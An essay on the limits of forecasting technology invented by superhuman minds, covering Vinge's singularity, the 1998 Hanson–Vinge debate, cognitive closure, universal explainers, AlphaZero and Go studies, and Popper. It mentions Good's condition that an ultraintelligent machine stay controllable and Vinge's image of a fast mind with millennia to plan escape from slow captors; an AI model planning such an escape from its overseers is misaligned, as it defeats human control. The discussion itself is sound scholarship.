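# Anticipating What One Cannot Understand: The Limits of Forecasting Advanced Technology

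## What the question is and how it arose

Forecasters usually predict things they would understand well enough if they happened. Forecasting is harder when the future depends on a mind much more capable than the forecaster's own, because that mind may invent things the forecaster could not understand. The question is whether a limited mind can foresee such inventions, or at least prepare for them. Philosophers, decision theorists and computer scientists have each worked on parts of this problem, and technology forecasters face it whenever they assume that something other than present-day humans will do the inventing.

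To anticipate something is to have justified expectations about it before it happens, at any level of detail. To comprehend something is to be able to follow how and why it works once someone has shown and explained it. People often do one without the other. An airline passenger anticipates landing in Lisbon but may have no idea what keeps the aircraft up. Someone reading a detective novel can comprehend the last chapter without ever having suspected the murderer. The dispute is over how much people can anticipate about something they cannot comprehend at all.

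The problem entered discussions of technology partly through science fiction. In 1966 Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, published his second story, *Bookworm, Run!* According to Wikipedia, its hero is a chimpanzee given human-equivalent intelligence by surgery and an experimental wireless link to its brain. Vinge thought the important story would have been the sequel, about the first human with amplified intelligence. He never wrote it, but he once tried something similar. John Campbell, the editor of the magazine *Analog*, rejected it in a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

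In his collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, Vinge drew a general lesson from the letter. He had extrapolated from existing technology in the ordinary way and found himself "precipitated over an abyss". Any writer who imagines an intelligence greater than the human faces the same problem, and history itself will reach that point once such intelligences exist. He wrote that extrapolation will then fail, forecasters will need new models, and the world will pass beyond human understanding. The last two claims are different, because if forecasters need new models, the fault may lie only with extrapolation and some other model may work, whereas if the world passes beyond our understanding, no model we could follow will work.

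Campbell's verdict was narrower than either claim because he was judging only fiction. A novelist has to show a superhuman character thinking and speaking, whereas a forecaster does not have to specify those thoughts. Even for fiction, he probably overstated the case. Broderick (2012) observed that science-fiction writers are "rarely silenced" by the difficulty, since they can at least describe the runaway progress towards it.

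### Von Neumann, Good and Vinge

Others had expressed similar ideas before Vinge. In his 1958 memoir *John von Neumann*, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his late friend about the accelerating progress of technology. In Ulam's paraphrase, that progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The remark does not explicitly mention any limit on what people can know. Vinge later read it as a claim that the situation would become unknowable, though he noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect.

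The idea of that intellect came from the British mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Such a machine would now be called a superintelligence, an agent much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Good's argument is about speed and capability and does not depend on whether humans could foresee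 the results.

Vinge joined the two strands. In a 2001 interview, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he said he had first used the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. He chose it because he thought the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so what followed would be "in some sense unknowable". In a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. For the physics behind the comparison, the Long Now Foundation cites Stephen Hawking's remark that at a singularity the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down. Vinge also complained that writers who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back far enough for the world to remain intelligible.

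The fullest statement came ten years later, when Vinge (1993) presented *Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He argued that animals adapt hardly faster than natural selection, which must test every solution in the real world. Humans can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such tests much faster still would create a regime as different from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. Vinge expected this change between 2005 and 2030. He wrote that science-fiction writers had felt the effect first, as "an opaque wall across the future". They had once set their strangest fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to "the unknowable . . . soon".

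This is thin evidence for unknowability, and Vinge half admitted it. He wrote that he had only analogies for what would happen a month or two after the event, chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals. That analogy is a reason to expect a very large change, but it supports unknowability only if humans would stand to the new minds as animals stand to humans in the relevant respect, which is the point in dispute.

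The word "singularity" took on so many senses that it became hard to argue about. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine and found three main groups among them. One is accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster. Another is Good's intelligence explosion, which results in superintelligence. The third, which Sandberg credited to Vinge, is the prediction horizon, beyond which rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge and experience. People often hold all three ideas together, but Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence, pointed out that the strong versions tend to contradict one another. For example, someone who describes the year 2099 by extending the historical growth of computing power past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines has already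 assumed that there is no prediction horizon.

Only the prediction limit is relevant here. It does not depend on the shape of a growth curve or on when superintelligence arrives, and it would apply even if that took a thousand years.

### Four kinds of ignorance

"Unknowable" can describe at least four conditions, and writers on the future often slide from one to another without noticing.

The mildest kind is ignorance of details. The nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about "singular points", at which a tiny cause decides a large result. The examples that Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* reproduces include "the little spark which kindles the great forest". A forester at the end of a dry summer understands fire and can anticipate one, even though he cannot name the spark or the day. Better measurement reduces some ignorance of this sort. Where it does not, the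 forecaster can estimate something coarser, such as how much of the forest will burn in a season. Maxwell himself was gloomier, and held that prediction becomes impossible where an imperceptible deviation decides which of two valleys a thing descends into. The forester is better off because there are many sparks and most of them lead to the same outcome.

Doctors in the spring of 1895 had a different problem. None of them could have included a photograph of the bones in a living hand on a list of coming instruments, because nobody had thought of such a thing. Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of that year, and surgeons were using them within weeks. X-ray photography had been an unconceived possibility, one that nobody has yet thought of but that people could understand if told. SF Encyclopedia reports the view that earlier versions of our own culture could not have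 predicted our present life among networks and mobile phones, which would make unconceived possibilities quite ordinary. If so, people could still have understood this life if told about it, since those who grew up without the internet learned to use it. Measurement does not help to anticipate such possibilities, because one does not know what to measure. It may help to search more widely, draw on other people's imaginations, or reserve some probability for whatever the list has left out.

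An incomprehensible possibility is one that people could not understand even if someone explained it to them. Examples have to come from other species, because a person who could fully describe a human case would already partly understand it. Evidence that such cases exist for humans must therefore be indirect. The usual examples involve animals. A dog may watch its owner read a newspaper every morning for ten years without getting any closer to understanding the news. Vinge imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight. He wanted to separate minds that are merely faster than ours from minds that are deeper. The dog can still learn that a walk follows the newspaper, which is a modest kind of anticipation, and it can depend on an owner who understands the news.

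Before the event, the X-ray and the newspaper look alike to those who cannot foresee them. Both are unknown unknowns, relevant things that one does not know and does not know to ask about. Whether such a thing can be understood becomes clear only when somebody tries to explain it, so a forecaster who has often been surprised by possibilities they had not thought of cannot conclude from those surprises that anything is incomprehensible.

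People can understand an event and foresee it, yet still be unable to plan for it. A party crossing a loaded snow slope may know what an avalanche is, and that one is coming, without knowing which way to step. Vinge used this image for the approach to superhuman intelligence. In his account, humans start the process and have some freedom to set its initial conditions, but "it may not be clear what the right guiding nudge really is". People just as commonly prepare for events they have not foreseen. A household that stores water, keeps a torch and pays for insurance has prepared for emergencies that none of its members has imagined. An inability to plan is remedied more by the choice of plan than by further knowledge. A suitable plan does acceptably in many different futures, or keeps choices open until more is known.

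These differences matter to the usual argument about superintelligence because each of its steps needs separate support. Even if we cannot say what a superintelligence will invent, we might be able to understand the invention. And even if we could not understand it, preparation might still be useful.

### The 1998 debate

Vinge's critics pressed several of these points five years after the essay. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that conversations about the singularity ranged too widely to examine any one topic properly, so he set up a written exchange. He invited 34 people to comment. Thirteen did so (Good was invited but did not comment), and Vinge then answered them. The discussion continued from 6 to 20 September 1998 on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, where anyone could join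 in. Much of the criticism concerned Vinge's statement, published in *Wired* in 1995 and kept in Elon University's record of predictions, that the singularity was so named because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept many capable people from thinking seriously past a certain point. He borrowed a comparison from Sandberg, who had likened the effect to believers ending an inquiry by invoking the will of God. He said some of Vinge's admirers regularly rebuked anyone who attempted the analysis, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them in turn. Hanson saw the future as a fog of possibilities that thickens with distance, not a wall, and he doubted that humans would understand greater minds as poorly as a goldfish understands humans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that the values of a superintelligence's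 makers would provide one basis for prediction. He also pointed out that anyone who accepted the strong claim, that nothing can be known about the later world, would have no reason to try to make the transition go well.

Both complaints concern the effects of believing the claim, which could be discouraging and still be true. The physicist Michael Nielsen addressed its truth more directly by asking what a prediction is. On his account, to predict is to have grounds for treating some possible futures as more likely than others. Before the 1996 American presidential election, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information justified a very high probability that he would. A complete horizon would therefore require that nothing we know makes any future beyond it more likely than any other. Nielsen thought this ridiculous, if only because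 the laws of physics already rule out some futures.

Vinge softened his position in his replies. He remarked that this group mostly doubted that the aftermath of superhuman intelligence would be unknowable, whereas people in earlier conversations had mostly doubted that anyone could build a human-equivalent mind. He now claimed that superhuman intelligence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and called this mild form of his claim still very credible. The prediction horizon was part of what he had meant by "singularity", but he explained the metaphor as a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed, which did not require anything to become infinite.

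His intuition still favoured the strong version of unknowability, but he conceded that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, perhaps slowly. Over the previous five or ten years he had also come to find a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but have extraordinarily good intuition supplied by a vast unconscious organisation underneath. He also said that he enjoyed speculating about such beings, and that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the transition turned out to be gradual. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are unknowable in any strict sense.

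Hanson (1998) quickly accepted the revision. In a message of 7 September in *Singularity*, he wrote that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and that it was hard to object much to the refined wording. He then turned to timing. He thought most thoughtful people would grant that a billion years of further progress might produce a world we can hardly envision, whereas Vinge expected such a world within a few years of the first superhuman machines.

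The change of topic left the revised wording largely unexamined. "Less understandable" doesn't specify how much less. It could mean that forecasters can predict outcomes but not details, that they can predict only what physical law imposes, or that they can predict almost nothing that would help them choose what to do. By September 1998 both men accepted that some things can be known about what lies beyond the supposed wall, but they had not settled which things.

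## Whether anything lies permanently beyond human understanding

Vinge and Hanson left open how much people could understand of minds more intelligent than their own. If some possibilities are incomprehensible, no amount of teaching or time will help us understand them, and forecasters can at most anticipate their effects. If none are, every future invention is at worst an unconceived possibility, which somebody could explain to us afterwards. Philosophers argued about such limits long before anyone applied them to superintelligence, usually with consciousness and language as their examples.

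### The case for a limit

The standard term, cognitive closure, comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn's 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* A kind of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if it can never form the concepts needed to grasp it. Closure therefore depends on the mind. A monkey may grasp things that a rat cannot, and a person may grasp things that a monkey cannot. A mind's inability to grasp something doesn't make that thing any less real or natural.

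McGinn thought that humans cannot grasp whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness. Through introspection we know our conscious states, but we learn nothing about the brain tissue behind them. We can observe the tissue with our senses, but only as an object in space, and we never perceive consciousness in it. McGinn argued that we cannot infer the property from what we observe in the brain either, because the concepts we introduce to explain observations stay close in kind to the things observed. This last claim is doubtful, since nobody has ever seen anything resembling a quantum state, yet physicists formed the concept with the help of mathematics and now teach it to undergraduates. Even if McGinn was right about this one property, our understanding of future technology would be limited only if some technology depended on it.

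The linguist Noam Chomsky had earlier given a more general reason to expect limits. In the 1970s he divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. He reasoned from biology that a child learns a language quickly from little evidence because its mind is built to consider only certain kinds of grammar, and that the same structure would prevent it from learning a sufficiently different language in the ordinary way. If people have a similar built-in capacity for forming scientific theories, it too should make some theories easy to find and put others out of reach. Chomsky gave the example of rats, which can learn quite complicated mazes but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered junction, because they have no concept of a prime number.

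The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that animals do not even understand the questions they cannot answer, whereas people can state the problem of consciousness and argue about it. The difference is real, but it applies only to mysteries we can state. If there are others, we would be in the rat's position and would not notice them. Chomsky's argument also has a gap, because people do not discover scientific theories in the way children acquire grammar. They use notation, instruments and centuries of other people's corrections, so a limit on what comes naturally to one mind may not limit what a scientific community can work out.

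Thomas Nagel claimed in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974) that there may be facts humans could never represent, even if the species lasted forever. His example was the experience of a bat that finds its way by echoes. The example does not carry over well to inventions, because engineers understand sonar thoroughly without knowing how echolocation feels. Bostrom similarly granted in the 1998 debate that people might be able to predict much of what a posthuman did without ever knowing what its experiences were like.

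In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel pointed out that people with a permanent mental age of nine cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. A society made up entirely of such people would have a language and some science, and its members might conclude that they could in principle understand everything in reality. They would be wrong, but could not learn this from their own experience. The case shows that our failure to conceive of anything beyond our understanding is poor evidence that no such thing exists, although it does not show that we are in the same position.

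Vinge applied this sort of contrast to machines. He called a human-equivalent mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity". He asked readers to imagine being locked up by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. For each week outside, the prisoner would have about 19,000 years to plan an escape. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be like. He thought minds could differ in this deeper way because a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would still gain no human insight.

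Speed evidently cannot make up for what a dog lacks, but this does not show that humans also lack something. A person could accept everything Vinge said about the dog and still hold that there is only one gap of this kind and that humans have already crossed it.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that nothing lies permanently beyond human understanding. He starts from Alan Turing's discovery in 1936 that one simple machine can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program and enough memory and time. A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules. If thinking is a form of computation, as Deutsch holds, then people could perform any operation that any other mind performs.

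Deutsch adds that people are "universal explainers", able to create and understand explanations without limit. If so, other minds could differ from ours only in speed and memory, and we can increase both by building computers. He also thinks belief in a realm closed to explanation is much like belief in the supernatural, since anything might be true there and no evidence would count against it.

Mathematics supports the claim about computation, but performing the steps of a computation is not the same as understanding it. A clerk who works through a chess program by hand will eventually produce a strong move, but may not know why it is strong. John Searle made the point famous in 1980 with the example of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without knowing any Chinese. Deutsch does not suppose that the clerk understands, because he holds that a mind has to create an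 explanation for itself. The universality of explanation is therefore a separate claim and needs its own evidence. The best evidence is the record of science, since people understand the inside of a star even though natural selection did not prepare them to. But this record is biased, because it includes only what people have managed to understand, and nobody could list the things they never will.

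In *Incomprehensible Minds*, a message he posted some weeks before the debate with Vinge, Hanson (1998) reached a similar conclusion from the study of minds. He wrote that psychology, computer science and related fields already have many useful concepts for classifying minds, which people can use to imagine a "zoo of possible minds" and work out when somebody might want to build each kind. He saw no reason to believe that such work would miss everything important, as the idea of an incomprehensible superintelligence implies. He thought that, given enough people and enough time, "we can compute and understand just about anything important". He also admitted that the apparent generality of human language and computation had "seduced" him.

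In his comments on Vinge that September, Hanson argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything, so their failure does not show that no mind can understand a more capable one. He thought understanding depends on whether a creature can think abstractly at all and how much it knows about minds in general. A very stupid computer can, in a sense, understand almost anything if someone explains it in enough detail. Even if understanding the most capable new minds required concepts nobody has yet developed, he saw little reason to think that no one could explain those concepts to us.

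Damien Sullivan, whose message Hanson was answering in July, had made a related complaint more bluntly. He thought it incoherent to argue from the universality of computation that machines can think, and then to suppose that the resulting machine does something beyond computation. This is a good reply to anyone who believes machines could exceed computation, but it does not rule out the more modest view that a machine might do something computable that no human could follow.

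In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney pointed out a further weakness in the animal comparison. Insects may not understand anything, so their failure to understand humans tells us little. Finney asked whether an insect's behaviour contains a model of the world that works when humans are part of it. Often it does. A butterfly treats a person as a large animal to be avoided, and lice and cockroaches do well around humans. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without coming close to understanding posthuman thought. His example supports limited anticipation but does not affect Hanson's larger claim about comprehension.

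In his formal reply Vinge had conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, and that several of the points behind his contrary intuition relied on assumptions about what superhumanity would be like, particularly an analogy with distributed computer systems. In a message of 19 September, which Finney and colleagues include, he wrote that the "innate flexibility of the human mind" had been enough to cope with past technological change, but that the coming change was very likely to be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. People who had augmented their own minds might cope with it easily. He compared the change to the growth of an early embryo into a child, which is so great that "horizon" seemed to him the wrong word.

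This restates the disagreement more than it settles it. The embryo comparison is mainly about whether a person who changed so much would still be the same person, and Hanson's earlier objection to the goldfish comparison can also be made to the chimpanzee one. Nagel's society of nine-year-olds is a harder case for Hanson because its members have language and can reason abstractly to some extent. If they could never understand Maxwell's equations, those abilities are not sufficient for universal understanding. Deutsch could reply that they are only slow, or that their teachers have not yet found the right method. No test clearly distinguishes a pupil who cannot learn something from one who has not learned it in the time available.

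### Explanations too long to read

Both Deutsch and Hanson rely on having enough time, but a lifetime limits how much a person can read. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, every day for 70 years, would read about 3.1 billion words. As plain text, that takes up less than 20 gigabytes and fits easily on a cheap memory stick.

Suppose a machine designs a chemical plant with *n* valves, each of which can be open or closed, and explains why the plant is safe. Each combination of valve settings is safe for a different reason, which takes ten plain words to state and which any literate person could follow. No pattern covers several combinations at once, so the explanation must cover all 2ⁿ combinations separately and is 10 × 2ⁿ words long.

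| Valves | Lines in the explanation | Time to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 million | about 3 months |
| 28 | about 270 million | about 61 years |
| 30 | about 1.1 billion | 3.5 lifetimes |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | about 3,600 lifetimes |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion | about 3.7 million lifetimes |
| 62 | about 4.6 quintillion | about 15 billion lifetimes |

One person could finish reading the explanation for 28 valves by doing nothing else, but nobody could finish the one for 30. Dividing the work among more readers helps little, because each additional valve doubles the number of readers required, and 62 valves would require more people than are now alive. Faster reading helps little for the same reason. A mind that read a thousand times faster than a person could manage only about ten more valves in the same time.

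Hanson had answered that humanity as a whole does not share an individual's limits on complexity, since groups already manage systems that none of their members fully understands. Sullivan's example, in the posts of Finney and colleagues, was the Boeing 747, which he had heard no single person could fully understand. Groups do build such systems, but if 3,600 people each spent a lifetime on one part of the explanation for 40 valves, each would know why their own combinations were safe and would have to trust the others about the rest. The group would have checked the plant without any member following the whole explanation.

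Defenders of universality can object that a list of a trillion cases is hardly an explanation. Scientists explain things by finding regularities, and a good explanation replaces an enormous list with a page, as Newton's laws did for the motions of the planets. Whether people could understand a superintelligence's important inventions therefore depends largely on whether those inventions would have short explanations. The theory of computation shows that some objects have no description much shorter than themselves, but not that useful machines are generally among them. People have so far preferred to build things with regular structures, partly because they had to understand them, and an inventor without human limitations would have less reason to do so.

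A resource limit still differs from cognitive closure because people can partly work around it. The plant's owner can ask about the combination in use this morning and get a ten-word answer. Auditors can check a random sample of lines, and a mathematician may one day discover a pattern everyone else missed. None of this would help with a theory to which we were cognitively closed, because we couldn't understand any page of it. However, someone who has to decide by Friday whether to switch on the plant couldn't fully understand either kind of explanation in time.

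A contributor to the 1998 exchange argued in *Re: The Singularity* that people could eventually understand bigger and faster minds in detail, but that the understanding might be obsolete by the time it came. The contributor compared this to an old processor trying to break codes that a much newer one generates and changes every day. The old processor can do the calculation, but it always finishes after the code has changed. So even if some form of universality is true, it may give a forecaster little help.

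### If intelligence is not one scale

Talk of minds above and below ours assumes that minds can be ranked. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, rejects this assumption in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium. He says nobody can rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel by intelligence, because zoologists have many measures of different kinds of thinking but no overall measure. Squirrels remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, and that artificial minds will be different from ours but not necessarily above them.

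Two minds cannot be ranked if each is better at something, but if one is better at everything that matters for some purpose, they can be compared without a single scale. A decathlete who beats a child in all ten events is better at the decathlon, even if there is no correct way to add up the points. Kelly replies that engineering always involves trade-offs, so no single mind could exceed people in every respect, but this is a prediction about which machines people will manage to build, and it could be wrong.

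Some things could be permanently beyond human understanding even if minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. A mind that we could build might understand something no human ever could, yet be very bad at other tasks. Kelly's view arguably makes such cases more likely. If there are very many kinds of thinking and ours is, as he puts it, stuck in one corner, then the other kinds could include more that we cannot follow. His own list of possible minds includes one that uses quantum computing and whose "logic is not understandable to us".

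A machine that surpasses people in one field may still be comprehensible to them in others. It might design proteins by methods nobody can follow, yet arrange a timetable in an ordinary way. People could also understand things that the machine does not. A forecaster who takes Kelly seriously would have to assess comprehension one subject at a time.

Kelly is also sceptical of arguments from universal computation, for a reason that bears on Deutsch. Computers are equivalent given unlimited memory and time, but no real computer has either. Two very different systems will not be equivalent in real time, so he thinks the material a mind runs on affects the kind of thinking it can do well. He also claims that only brain-like tissue could produce very human-like thought. This does not follow from the point about time, since a fast enough machine of another kind might still keep up.

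### Evidence from chess and Go

Board games are a rare case where researchers can examine some of this directly, because programs have clearly surpassed people at them and researchers can measure whether people learn from the programs. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess ideas from AlphaZero that human players did not have, and to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero, made by Google DeepMind, had learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

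The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the space of the program's internal activity, that is, the numbers its neural network computes for each position. When AlphaZero considers a move it explores many possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. Schut and colleagues looked for a direction *v* along which the preferred continuation scored at least as high as a rejected one at every step:

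*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

Here *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's activity at step *t* of the preferred and rejected lines of play. Among the directions that satisfied these conditions, the researchers chose a sparse one, with few components far from zero, so that it would capture mainly one idea. To focus on advanced ideas, they used positions on which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed.

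For each candidate concept, the team next took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and checked whether it improved on new examples. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts. The team then compared how well each remaining concept could be rebuilt from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games, and dropped 27.1% of them because they fit the human games too well.

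Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and then attempted new puzzles that used the same concepts. Nobody told them the concepts' names or descriptions. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The four players' scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they solved 25% of the puzzles before studying the continuations and 47% afterward. Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

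One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. A grandmaster moved White's bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first put the bishop on a different square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then withdrew it to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move had weakened the position around Black's king, which let AlphaZero give up its queen for a bishop and a knight a few moves later. Without that weakness, the sacrifice would have lost the game. Strong players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the combination surprised them. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from none out of four to two out of four.

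These results are good evidence that chess still contained possibilities that no one had conceived of after centuries of expert study, and that people could learn at least some of them from examples. The size of the effect is much less certain, because there were only four players and no comparison group took the second test without the lesson. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that puzzle difficulty varied and that the players may have just learned to look for stranger moves, although they think players this strong are less prone to that than weaker ones.

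The study could not have found an incomprehensible concept, because its method discarded anything that another program could not learn quickly. The discarded 97.6% of candidates were not necessarily beyond human understanding either. Many may have represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position, and no human tried to learn the rejected ones. It is also unclear how well the grandmasters understood what they had learned. They could find more of the moves and commented intelligently on the plans, but the researchers wrote that it was not immediately clear what exactly the example positions had in common. A player can acquire a skill this way without being able to explain it.

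*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath and colleagues, 2022) found that many human chess concepts could be read from the program's internal activity, even though it had never seen a human game. People and AlphaZero had evidently arrived at some of the same ideas because they were learning the same game. This favours Hanson's expectation of overlap, at least in a subject that has fixed rules and that people have studied for a long time.

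Go provides evidence from many more players. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, the program estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play its 37th move in the second game. The following year Ke Jie, then ranked first, lost three games to a later version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his comment that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

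*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) reports that professional Go players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared, and that new moves became more common and more closely associated with good play. The study covered more than 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021, and used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's own choice. *Computers and chess masters* describes related work by Choi and colleagues, who found that the quality of moves had been fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in early 2017. Move quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved considerably more than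 older ones.

A comparison within South Korea makes it more likely that the programs caused the change. According to the same review, another study by Shin and colleagues found that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

Better play could come from understanding the programs' ideas or from memorising their moves. Agreement between human moves and those of a program like AlphaGo Zero has increased steeply since 2017, and *Hybrid social learning* suggests that people copy the machine's solutions and pass them on. Shin and colleagues' finding about novelty is some evidence against pure copying, but a move that is new to the historical record may still come straight from a player's computer. The comparison of human and program moves also shows that agreement had been growing slowly over the previous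 300 years. Human players were coming to play more like the programs without knowing it, as one would expect if much of what the programs discovered was something humans had not yet thought of but could have.

The gap in strength between go programs and people remains very large. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero's rating as 5,185 on the Elo scale, a measure of playing strength derived from results. No human has exceeded 3,900. The standard Elo formula predicts that a player 1,285 points weaker would score about one point in every 1,600 games. Some of that difference must come from calculation, since programs examine many more positions than people can, and some may come from ideas that nobody has yet extracted. The studies of human improvement do not separate the two, so nobody can say how much of the gap is a difference in understanding.

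To look for an incomprehensible idea, researchers would have to keep the concepts that programs learn easily and people do not, and then try seriously to teach them to people. Schut and colleagues gave their grandmasters a fixed amount of time and suggest that players might learn more in a longer study, where they could try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. If the players still failed after years of this, closure would become a more plausible explanation, though the teaching might have been bad or the idea too long for anyone to learn.

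## What logic and computation theory rule out

The grandmasters and Go professionals learned from stronger players' moves after seeing them, but a forecaster has to commit beforehand. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued that some forecasts are impossible for any forecaster, however able. Their arguments improve on comparisons with dogs and goldfish because they don't depend on guesses about what a superhuman mind would be like. But they usually rule out less than their summaries suggest.

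### Popper's argument

The philosopher of science Karl Popper aimed the best-known of these arguments at what he called historicism, the belief that laws of history allow people to predict its course. Marx was one of his main targets. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, works from the version in the 1957 preface to Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism*, which has five steps:

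1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Therefore the historicist's main aim is misguided, and historicism collapses.

McDonough illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and resources were limited. The prediction failed because people later learned how to produce more food and manage land better, which Malthus could not have known. The example shows that new knowledge can upset a forecast, but not that logic makes such failures unavoidable.

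The argument depends on step 2. Popper supported it by saying that, if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this convincing but admitted that it was not a logical proof. He said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* dates the proof's publication to 1982, in *The Open Universe*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that no society can scientifically predict its own future states of knowledge.

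This limit applies to predicting one's own future knowledge, but people can predict what others will learn if they already know it themselves. A teacher can predict in September what her pupils will know about fractions in June. A superintelligence might similarly predict much of what human scientists would discover over the next century. People could not do the same for the superintelligence, because anyone who could say today, with good grounds, exactly what it was going to discover would have made the discovery first.

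In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines someone in the Old Stone Age predicting that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is, so the forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub. He then realises that by describing the wheel he has invented it, so nobody will invent it later.

### Predicting a discovery without making it

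In Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, the philosopher David Gordon objects that Popper's second step is true only by definition. Popper uses "future knowledge" to mean things people will know later but we do not know now, so it follows trivially that we know none of it. Gordon compares this to a professor telling his class that they will fail to answer some exam questions, because it is impossible to know the answer to a question whose answer you don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's definition doesn't show that people in the future will know anything we don't.

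Gordon does not doubt that things we do not yet know will influence history, but his confidence rests on past experience, whereas Popper had promised a strictly logical proof. The objection is correct, but it does little to weaken Popper's argument. Hardly anyone believes that science is about to stop, so a defender can add the factual premise that it will continue.

Gordon mentions a more damaging reply but chooses not to rely on it. Predicting that somebody will make a discovery is different from stating what the discovery is. At the beginning of the twentieth century, some people predicted television and what it would do without understanding how to make a television set. MacIntyre's forecaster could likewise have said only that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads over flat ground. He would have invented nothing, and a companion who believed him might usefully have started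 clearing a road.

Forecasters can sometimes state the content of a discovery without making it. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964, but nobody knew that it existed until experimenters found it in 2012. MacIntyre's example of the wheel works because the hard part is mostly having the idea, and anyone with suitable tools can do the rest. When the hard part is checking or building, a description may come decades before the discovery or invention. Mathematicians can already write down both possible answers to many unsolved yes-or-no questions, and they will prove some of those answers next year.

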